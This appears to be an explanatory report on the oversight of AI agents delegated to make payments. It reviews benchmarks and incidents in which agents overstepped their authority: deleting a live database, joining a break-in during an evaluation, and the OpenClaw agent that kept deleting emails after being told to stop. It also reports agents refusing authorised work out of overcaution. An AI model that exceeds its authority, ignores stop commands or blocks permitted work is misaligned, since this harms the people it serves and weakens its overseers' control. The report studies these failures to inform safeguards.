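One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, while a convenient shortcut doesn't look like an attack, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also doesn't show that attacks matter less, because an attacker can choose the most damaging action and keep trying. But a council that has protected its agent against forged invoices still faces the risk that the agent may exceed its authority when an honest supplier writes that he can't pay his staff unless his $5,200 bill is paid today.

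The agents also overstepped about as often when an unauthorised action would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data, as when it would not. In 91 matched pairs, they did so in 17.9% and 20.8% of runs respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the rate does not describe everyday use

Every task in AuthorizationBench is derived from a case in which an agent overstepped its authority, and each puts the agent under some pressure to do so again. The council therefore should not take the 19.2% rate to mean that about 19 of its 100 daily invoices would lead to unauthorised actions. Most of those invoices match their orders and give the agent no reason to do anything but pay. The benchmark also omits, by design, access controls that would block the unauthorised action, whereas the council's payment system would refuse a $6,800 payment whatever the agent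 decided.

Other features of the tests could make the rate too low. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the tests could not detect a breach that develops over weeks. The simulated user replied whenever the agent asked, always wanted the same thing and never approved an unauthorised request, though a tired clerk might approve one. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

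The failures were evidently concentrated in certain combinations of task and agent. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, which gave 720 combinations. In 24.3% of these, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts. If every run had carried the same independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47% (1 − 0.808³ ≈ 0.47). A council can look for these concentrations, such as one kind of invoice that the payment agent always mishandles, before it lets the agent make payments.

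Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning setting and field. But it doesn't prove that asking prevents breaches, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they are already being careful. Agents both asked something and overstepped in 313 runs, and in 214 of those (68%) they asked only after their first unauthorised action. An agent that accepts the joiner's price and then asks the clerk whether the price is right may already have bound the council.

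### Judging an action and taking it

A buyer might assess an agent by asking what it would do in some awkward cases. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether the answers are a good guide to behaviour. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models each judged every scenario five times.

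The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in only one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a file to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the file permanently.

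When judging whether an agent should act, the models were strict about scope. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action was to move a meeting. In one version the user had asked for the move, and in the other the user had only asked the agent to find and report calendar conflicts. Across the 12 pairs, removing the request reduced the share of answers in favour of acting by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. The people who labelled the scenarios were less strict, and in 8 of the 12 cases without a request, most of them still thought the agent should act.

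Pochampally then took half of the pairs, 48 scenarios in all, and gave them to the models as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had judged appropriate. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen one of the two asking options in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

This result is a reason not to rely on interviews with an agent, but it doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authority. When the models had tools, they no longer saw the proposed action, so a model might have chosen a milder one that needed no permission. The answer format was also different, and the task never mentioned permission. Any of these changes could have caused part of the drop, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

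Three of the models also took tests in which a written rule determined whether to act or ask. They scored between 97.3% and 100% on balanced accuracy, the average of their scores on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. (A model that always asked would get 50%.) All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. The three models also decided correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a set of retail customer-service tasks with working tools, and never attempted an unauthorised action. This suggests that models can follow a stated limit, at least when the rule is readily available and the decision is short.

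The benchmark has several weaknesses:

- Three computer science students supplied the human labels. On whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
- A crude rule based on keywords, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, matched the students' labels more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so agreement with the students is poor evidence of good judgement.
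- Equivalent ways of putting the same question changed how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points.
- Of the 24 pairs that were meant to vary only the stakes or the reversibility, 13 also changed something else.
- The scenarios are invented, and the tests of written rules covered short decisions instead of whole jobs.

The students' disagreement points to a problem beyond this benchmark. If three people who know the facts can't agree on whether an agent had permission, the scope of the grant is unclear, and it makes little sense to score the agent on obeying it.

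An agent can also be too cautious, and Pochampally describes two other benchmarks from 2026 that show this. In AgentBoundary, models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, models that judged proposed actions held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. A payment agent with this fault would stay within its authority but delay payments to the council's suppliers.

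### What vague instructions do

The best evidence on vagueness comes from experiments that change only the wording of a task. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 kinds of maintenance task on software systems, such as deleting old files, undoing a release or silencing an alert. The versions differed in how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks with no person approving their steps.

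How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named it exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted achieved the intended result and nothing more. That figure fell to 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several objects. Agents often picked a plausible object and went ahead. The payment agent could do the same if a clerk told it to pay "the joiner's invoice" when three were open.

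Stating the action vaguely did less damage. Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). AuthorizationBench likewise found that agents overstepped about as often when harm would follow as when it would not.

The rates in this study are very high, partly because the headline figure leaves out runs in which the agent did nothing. Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the remaining runs, depending on the configuration, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Most of the instructions were also deliberately vague, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

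In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agent products in the paper's illustration deleted the passwords.

The researchers prepared 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the user had consented to. They ran the scenarios in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with three models. Removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping with all three models. The table compares these results with those of Ji and colleagues.

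| Test | Clear wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, GLM-4.6: runs with an out-of-scope action | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Qu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7: same measure | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6: same measure | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| Ji and colleagues: runs that exceeded the scope, among those in which the agent acted | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Clearer wording made less difference in a broader test. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the effect they found there as an upper bound. Their full set of 500 also varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features. For GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the effect of clearer wording was 2.6 percentage points in the full set, compared with 17.1 in the 76 scenarios. A council that improves the wording of a messy real process may see a gain closer to the smaller figure.

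In the larger set, the harness often mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues. The gap was much smaller in AuthorizationBench, which used newer models and different tasks, with rates of 18.1% for OpenHands and 19.6% for Anthropic's harness. A council that chose OpenHands for its caution might therefore see little benefit on its own tasks.

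The rates in *Overeager Coding Agents* are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring contained no overstepping, all of them in one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026) also reports agents overstepping, in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks across 20 pairings of agent and model. This is weak confirmation, because *SNARE* set out to construct scenarios that elicit overstepping, and both papers have a corresponding author at the firm Quantstamp.

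### Breaches of clear limits

The same experiments provide some evidence that clear wording is not enough. Even when the user's consent was spelled out, two of the three models in Claude Code overstepped in 3 of 76 scenarios. When Ji and colleagues named the target exactly, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. This figure overstates the problem because some of those instructions were vague about what to do with the target, and because it includes runs in which the agent worked on the right object but used a broader command than it needed.

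Users report such breaches too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. It found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories. In 13.0% of the descriptions the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it had departed from an agreed plan, in 7.5% it had gone beyond the task, and in another 4.2% it had taken a consequential step without asking.

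These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. People rarely post about an agent that did as they asked, and about three-quarters of the posts that described a failure came from three forums centred on coding. The researchers had only the user's word that an instruction was explicit. Still, poor wording is unlikely to explain all 863 descriptions of ignored instructions. Complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans, together with two smaller categories, fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if users complained more about other things, and the share of complaints about wasted time and money did rise.

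Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the categories. Participants generally expected the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. These included bypassing a security control and taking a major step without permission. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they were partly imagining failures they had never experienced. But if they are right, complaints will under-represent the most serious breaches. For example, a supplier is less likely to write to the council about receiving too much than about receiving too little.

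### Incidents and unreleased models

Agents have also exceeded their authority at companies, outside these experiments. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental firms depend on. A coding agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups. The user had meant the agent to work only on the copy, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. It looks like the grant of authority was vague and the agent had access to far more than its job required.

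Other cases are harder to attribute to vagueness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in just 10 runs (about 8%). In July 2026, agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

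In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the decision followed internal safety tests in which the model, among other problems, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had good reason to state the scope clearly in its own tests, so vague instructions are a less likely explanation, though outsiders would need to see the instructions to be sure. The decision also shows that a developer can consider this fault serious enough to delay a product.

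A person would normally know, without a written rule, that an evaluation doesn't authorize them to break into another company. But agents in a cybersecurity test are assigned to break into systems, so the July attack is weak evidence of how an agent would handle invoices.

### How far a clearer grant would help

The stronger experiments support the view that vague grants are to blame. When researchers changed only the wording of the task, the rate of overstepping fell, sometimes to zero. The near-perfect scores on written rules also support this view. Making a grant clearer takes little effort too. For example, the council can tell its agent to pay invoice 4417 instead of "the joiner's invoice".

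The evidence that agents still overstep comes from smaller numbers, users' accounts and incidents whose exact instructions are mostly unknown. But this claim needs much less support, because even if clear wording prevented nine breaches in ten, a process that runs all year would still produce some. The most favourable results also come from the easiest conditions, in which a model reads a rule and immediately applies it to a short case. The payment agent reads its rules and then works through a hundred invoices, some from suppliers with a persuasive reason for an exception. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, repeated pressure sometimes led the agent to act outside even a clearly stated purpose.

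None of these benchmarks varied both the clarity of the limit and the length of the work, so nobody knows how quickly the benefit of a clear rule fades over a long run. On present evidence, precise wording is likely to prevent many breaches, but the council should not rely on it to prevent the expensive ones, which need limits in the payment system.

Some instructions also can't be worded precisely. The council can state an exact amount or account number, but it can't define "genuine debts" as exactly, and agents did worst when they had to interpret phrases like that.

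The council can measure its own agent's behaviour before the agent goes live. It should let the agent act in a copy of the payment system, because a model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what it does. The test invoices should sit close to the limits and include ordinary pressures, such as a late fee that falls due tomorrow, an order that nearly matches the invoice or a polite request from a councillor with no authority over payments. If the agent handled 300 varied cases like these without a breach, the council could be 95% confident that its breach rate on similar cases was below 1%. The council would have to repeat the test after changing the model or harness, since either change can affect the result.

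## What should make the system stop, and how can it stop safely?

An agent that has passed its tests can still go wrong in live use. For example, an update might break the check for duplicate invoices, and the payment agent would then pay bills twice until something stopped it. The council has to decide in advance what will stop the agent, because otherwise it could keep making duplicate payments while a clerk works out what to do.

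### Six kinds of stopping point

| Stopping point | The council's version | What detects it | Is the agent's cooperation necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complete | No matched invoices left to pay | The agent, or the payment system if it checks the queue itself | Yes, unless the payment system checks |
| Time or budget spent | 6 p.m., or $50 of computing charges in a day | A clock or a meter | No |
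| Limit reached | $150,000 paid in a day | The payment system | No |
| Abnormal pattern | More than ten payments in five minutes | A monitoring program that can block payments | No |
| Lost contact with the principal | No signal from the purchase-order records for five minutes | The payment system | No |
| Human command | A clerk presses a stop button | The clerk | Only if the command goes to the agent as a message |

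A stop that needs the agent's cooperation may fail when the agent itself has malfunctioned. The council can let the agent finish work by itself on an ordinary day, but the payment system should also reject any payment without an open invoice.

Lost contact is easy to miss because a broken connection may not produce an alarm. The council can have the records system send a signal every minute and the payment system refuse payments when the signals stop. It could also require a clerk to confirm each morning that someone is on duty before any payments go out.

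Reaching a limit stops the payments but not necessarily the agent. When the day's total reaches $150,000, the agent can still write to suppliers, and it may resend the refused request hundreds of times. If the council wants the agent to pause as well, the refusal also has to trigger a suspension of the agent's account.

### What a delay costs

The council can estimate its exposure to a fault with a simple formula:

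loss = rate of action × loss per action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a faulty batch pays 20 wrong invoices a minute, averaging $1,200. A clerk notices after four minutes, spends five minutes finding the head of finance and getting a decision, and needs one more minute to suspend the agent. The council loses

20 × $1,200 × (4 + 5 + 1) = $240,000.

When nobody is watching, the daily cap works better. It allows 125 payments of $1,200 ($150,000 ÷ $1,200), which take 6.25 minutes. If the agent had already paid $81,600 that day, the cap would stop the batch after 57 payments, in less than three minutes. The rule against more than ten payments in five minutes would stop it after 30 seconds and $12,000. But that rule would also stop the agent whenever it worked through a genuine backlog after a holiday, so the council needs someone who can check the queue and restart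 the agent.

Getting a decision took half of the ten minutes. If any clerk could stop the agent without asking, the loss would fall to $120,000, so it makes sense to let many people stop the agent and only a few restart it.

The same formula shows that caps don't help when losses are small but persistent. An agent that overpays every invoice by 1% loses only $1,200 a day, but after 200 working days it has also cost the council $240,000. The daily total never comes near $150,000. Someone would probably have to compare a sample of payments with the original orders to find the fault.

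The formula assumes that the rate and the loss per action stay the same and the council recovers nothing. The bank may return some of the money. In other settings, the fault can increase the loss from each further action, as it did at Knight Capital.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unwanted trading. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

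A program called SMARS split Knight's customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained a feature, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect that an order had been filled.

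In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange trading programme. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a colleague to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. That server sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

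That is about 1,500 trades a second, with an average loss of roughly $115 per trade. The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the program that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so employees had to know the figure to see that Knight had passed it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million within a second.

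So detection took little of the 45 minutes. Employees spent the time looking for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those too. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The council's clerks should be able to stop the payment agent before anyone knows why it is paying the wrong bills.

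### Trading limits and kill functions

Knight had broken an existing rule. SEC Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset total. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an abnormal price or size, including over a short period. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure, but because of a drafting mistake it said only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

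The EU also requires an emergency stop, or kill function. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm that uses trading algorithms must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which allows it to stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running. The regulation calls for different controls for different risks, with checks before an order goes out, live alerts for disorderly trading, and checks after the trade. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, considers an effective kill function essential to orderly markets (*Kill functionality*, 2017).

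*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue can cancel a firm's orders if the firm is technically unable to do so, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The stop therefore still works when the firm's own systems have failed.

### What carries over to AI agents

Most of this suits the payment agent. The council should connect its limits to the payment system, control them itself rather than leave them to the software supplier, and label each queued payment with the agent that requested it. The council's bank is the nearest equivalent to a trading venue. The agent should have its own account, because freezing the council's main account would also hold up salaries. The council could put $150,000 into the agent's account each morning and allow no overdraft, so that the cap would hold even if the payment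 system failed.

But a trading program sends one kind of instruction in a fixed format, and a kill function cancels the pending ones. The payment agent also writes letters. If it tells the joiner that the council accepts his $6,800 price, the message may have legal effect before a clerk sees it, and by then a kill function can't cancel it. An abnormal letter is also much harder for a program to detect than an abnormal number of shares.

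Unlike Power Peg, which could only send orders, an AI agent may also find another route to the same result. If the council blocks the payment agent's access to the bank but leaves its mailbox open, the agent might email a clerk in another department and ask her to pay the bills by hand. The stop therefore has to cover every tool the agent can use to affect the outside world.

### The email agent that kept deleting

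In February 2026, an AI agent kept going after Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people connect to their email and other accounts. Yue explained in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier part of the session to save space and lost her instruction.

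Her screenshots show the agent issuing commands to delete emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The agent stopped only when she killed its processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had come to trust the same workflow over several weeks of small tasks, according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

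The accounts all rest on Yue's own posts, but they differ on the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. PC Gamer said the story might not be real, because it seemed strange that she never sent the word "stop" by itself.

A plain "stop" would probably have worked. Commenters told Yue that the word was hard-coded into OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The software evidently checked incoming messages for certain exact phrases and treated the rest as conversation. It is unclear whether the model read her other messages and carried on, or had not yet received them. According to release notes by OpenClaw (2026), a version released soon afterwards added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do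 not do that" to the list and accepted exclamation marks, but the notes do not list "Stop don't do anything".

OpenClaw therefore already had a stop outside the model, but its user didn't know how to operate it. Yue works on AI safety and called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Fortune, 2026), so the council shouldn't expect a frightened clerk to remember the right phrase. A button in the payment system needs no phrase. It should also work from a clerk's phone, because someone on a train can't get to a computer to kill its processes.

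Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule to get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that the file containing the rule survives compression, so the agent is less likely to lose it than the original instruction. But the rule works only if the agent follows it, and it gives the user no new way to stop the agent.

### Stopping every sub-agent

Suppose the council lets the payment agent share its work among three helpers that can each pay invoices. If a clerk stops only the payment agent, the helpers may carry on with the batches they already have. They may also be harder to notice, because the screen shows that the payment agent has stopped.

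OpenClaw's documentation page *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* shows that whether sub-agents stop depends on the exact command. Typing "/stop" in the chat that started the work cancels the active sub-agents and clears the chat's queue. If a program sends the ordinary command to abort a chat without identifying a particular run, the sub-agents keep running. They also keep running if the main agent finishes normally or runs out of time. By default, sub-agents can start further sub-agents to a depth of five, and up to eight can run at once. When a cancellation is incomplete, OpenClaw reports an error and states how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. The council should require the same reporting from any supplier, because a message confirming that the command was received does not prove that the work has ended.

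Killing a process may not end the work either. When OpenClaw's main program restarts, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, even if someone killed the program abruptly. This is useful after a power cut, but if the sub-agents were sending a faulty batch of payments, a technician who restarts the server to investigate could also restart the payments. Cloudflare, which sells tools for building AI agents, documents a command that stops a sub-agent immediately but lets it start again, with its stored data intact, the next time another program calls it.

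Withdrawing permission is safer for the council than hunting for processes. If every payment passes through one payment system, and every helper's authority depends on the payment agent's grant, then once the council withdraws that grant, the system can refuse all payments from the agent and its helpers. This works even for a helper that nobody knew about, or one that restarts an hour later.

The council can do this only for systems it controls. Reid and colleagues draw the same limit between one organisation's agents and another's. If an outside company runs the document reader, the council can stop sending it invoices and cancel its access, but it can't delete the copies the reader already holds or stop the reader's sub-agents. It would need a contract that requires the company to stop those sub-agents and provides a telephone number that someone answers at night.

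### How a sudden halt does harm

Suppose the payment system sends the joiner his $4,800, and a clerk stops the agent before it marks the invoice as paid. The money has gone, but the record still shows the invoice as unpaid. When the agent restarts, the check for earlier payments finds nothing, and the joiner gets another $4,800.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique reference that stays the same each time a program repeats a request. The council could build the key from the supplier's number and the invoice number. If the bank supported such keys and received the same one twice, it would pay only once. OpenClaw uses such a key when it returns a sub-agent's results to the agent that requested them. The protection fails if the agent creates a new key for each attempt, so the payment system should create the key. If a request ends without a reply, the system should check with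 the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

Stopping also leaves suppliers waiting. After three working days, the council would have about 300 unpaid invoices worth $360,000. A large waste contractor can wait, but a self-employed cleaner may need the money for rent. Once the agent restarts, the daily cap leaves only $30,000 a day for the backlog after the normal $120,000 of new bills, so catching up would take another 12 working days unless clerks paid some of the bills themselves.

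These costs are a reason to plan the halt, but they don't justify letting a faulty batch run. At 20 wrong payments a minute, the council loses as much in 15 minutes as it would owe all the waiting suppliers after three days, and most of those suppliers will eventually get their money.

### Safe states and compensating actions

A safe state is a condition in which a process can wait without the harm growing. Merely stopping may not produce one. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions whose value could change at any moment. The payment agent is easier to leave waiting, provided that each payment has either reached the bank or not left the council, and that clerks know which. The council could halt it in this order:

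1. The payment system refuses new payments from the agent and its helpers, and cancels those still in the queue.
2. The mail system blocks outgoing messages from the agent.
3. The payment system lets payments already at the bank finish, and marks any without a confirmation as unknown.
4. The agent has one minute to record its unfinished work, after which the host computer ends its processes.
5. A clerk checks the unknown payments with the bank, tells suppliers about the delay and pays urgent bills by hand.

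Blocking the payments first limits how much money can be lost during the later steps. If the agent could still make payments during a minute of cleanup, a faulty batch could cost another $24,000.

The council then has to deal with the mistakes the agent made before it stopped. In their 1987 paper "Sagas", the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database transaction into steps and giving each step a compensating action that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the transaction fails partway, the system can run the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. This may not restore exactly the situation that existed before the transaction began.

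| Completed step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The system reserved $4,800 of the joiner's monthly limit | Release the reservation | Nothing |
| The agent paid the wrong supplier | Ask the bank to recall the payment, or the supplier to refund it | A loss, if the supplier has spent the money and cannot repay |
| The agent accepted the joiner's higher price | Write to withdraw the acceptance | A binding promise, if the law treats the message as one |

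A compensating action needs authority, just as any other action does. The council's scope doesn't let the agent claim money back, and it probably shouldn't, because an agent that can't tell good payments from bad ones might recall the good ones. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the code that was working. A clerk should choose which payments to reverse. Each recall request should have its own idempotency key so that a supplier doesn't refund the same bill twice.

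### The minimal risk condition

Engineers who design self-driving vehicles have to plan for failures that happen when switching off would be dangerous. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, the system may rely on a person who is ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

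The safest condition a system can reach depends on what has failed. A car with a broken sensor may be able to reach the hard shoulder, while one that can't steer may have to stop in its lane. Stopping there still carries considerable risk, but less than driving on.

A manoeuvre that is usually safe can be dangerous in some circumstances. In October 2023, another car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it would have been reasonable to leave the traffic lane.

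How the payment agent stops should also depend on the failure. If it loses the purchase-order records, it can still accept new invoices and record when they arrived. If a clerk suspects that an attacker controls it, it should lose all access immediately, with no time to clean up. When the clerk can't tell which has happened, the council should assume an attack, since a few hours of unrecorded invoices are much easier to fix than another batch of stolen payments.

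At night the agent is like a Level 4 vehicle, because nobody is there to take over. The council should either build a halt that works without a clerk or let the agent pay only during office hours. The council can test the halt by having a clerk press the button during an ordinary working day and timing how long the last helper takes to stop. The measured time can replace the one minute assumed in the exposure calculation.

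## Which decisions should be passed to a person?

Escalation passes a single decision to a person while the payment agent carries on with the rest, whereas all the agent's work passes to people when a clerk stops it. If the council escalates too few cases, nobody looks at the payments most likely to go wrong, but if it escalates too many, the clerks go back to checking invoices all day.

### Four grounds for escalation

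Some decisions should go to a person because of their effects, however sure the agent is. Suppose a Danish firm that supplied playground swings wants its $4,700 by international transfer, which the council's bank can't recall. The bill matches its order, but a mistake would be permanent. Other decisions must go to a person because the law requires it. If a statute gives the head of finance the power to write off debts, the agent has to pass her a supplier's request to keep a $90 overpayment, even if the answer is obvious. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions and counts payments among them. Taken literally, that would send all 100 invoices a day to a clerk, so the council needs a way to choose which payments a person should approve.

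An agent should also escalate when it doesn't know enough to decide, because a fact is missing, two instructions conflict or the case is new. Suppose the agent has a standing rule to pay local firms within ten days. On the ninth day of a roofing firm's $4,600 invoice, the council's lawyers ask for payment to be withheld until the firm repairs a leak in the library roof. The agent could find a reason to prefer either instruction, but it has no authority to choose between two departments.

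In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before acting overstepped their authority less often, though this is only an association. Tomašev and colleagues argue that when uncertainty is high, cases should be escalated to a person as the need arises rather than at checkpoints fixed in advance. This relies on the agent to notice which cases need a person, but they also warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. A confidence threshold, as in a probabilistic delegation envelope, has the same weakness. The payment system should therefore escalate any problem a program can detect, such as a blank delivery date or two live instructions about one supplier, and leave only the remaining cases to the agent's judgement.

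A pattern across invoices can need a person's attention even when no single invoice looks odd. Suppose the council usually pays a plumber $5,000 a month, and this month his bills total $15,000. Each bill is within the $5,000 cap and the total is within the $20,000 limit, so the agent is allowed to pay them all. Someone should still find out whether a pipe burst or the plumber is billing twice. The agent's own decisions can also change over time. If it accepted loosely worded descriptions on 4% of invoices in January and 15% in June, either the suppliers have changed their wording or the agent has lowered its standard. A separate monitoring program should make these comparisons, because an agent that handles one invoice at a time may not have January's records.

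Finally, the agent should pass a case to a person when someone affected by its decision objects or asks for a human. Suppose the agent holds a self-employed cleaner's $600 invoice because her hours don't match the order, and she replies that a caretaker asked her to stay late. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, point out that people can suffer the consequences of a system they neither operated nor delegated anything to. They therefore need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. The agent shouldn't judge whether the cleaner's complaint deserves a hearing, because the complaint is about the agent. A clerk's telephone number on every message would let her bypass it. Some suppliers will call just to jump the queue, so an objection should guarantee that a person looks at the case, but not that payment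 comes sooner.

### When a review is worth its cost

For an ordinary matched invoice, the council can compare the cost of a review with the losses it prevents. Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong payment, L the loss the council can't recover, and c the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, a wrong payment gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L, plus c for the review. The review pays when

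p × (1 − d) × L + c < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%), the clerk catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a review takes her ten minutes at $36 an hour, or $6. The review pays when L is above

$6 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = $1,500.

If the council could recover none of a wrong payment, checking all 100 invoices would cost $600 a day and prevent about $480 of losses, so it would do better to check only the large ones. If it usually recovers half, L is half the invoice amount, and a review is worth its cost only for invoices above $3,000. The Danish transfer is worth checking in both cases.

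The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change (all the figures are invented):

| Invoices | p | d | Review pays when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 0.5% | 0.8 | $1,500 |
| All invoices, less effective reviewers | 0.5% | 0.4 | $3,000 |
| Exact match from a regular supplier | 0.05% | 0.8 | $15,000 |
| Loosely worded description | 5% | 0.8 | $150 |

The threshold rises when reviewers catch fewer errors. If clerks miss most errors, it would be better for a manager to find out why than to have them check more invoices, because each check is now worth half as much and a heavier load could make the clerks miss more. The last two rows suggest that the council should sort invoices by doubt as well as by size. An exact match would never be worth reviewing, since the agent can't pay more than $5,000, but a vague $200 invoice is worth ten minutes of a clerk's time.

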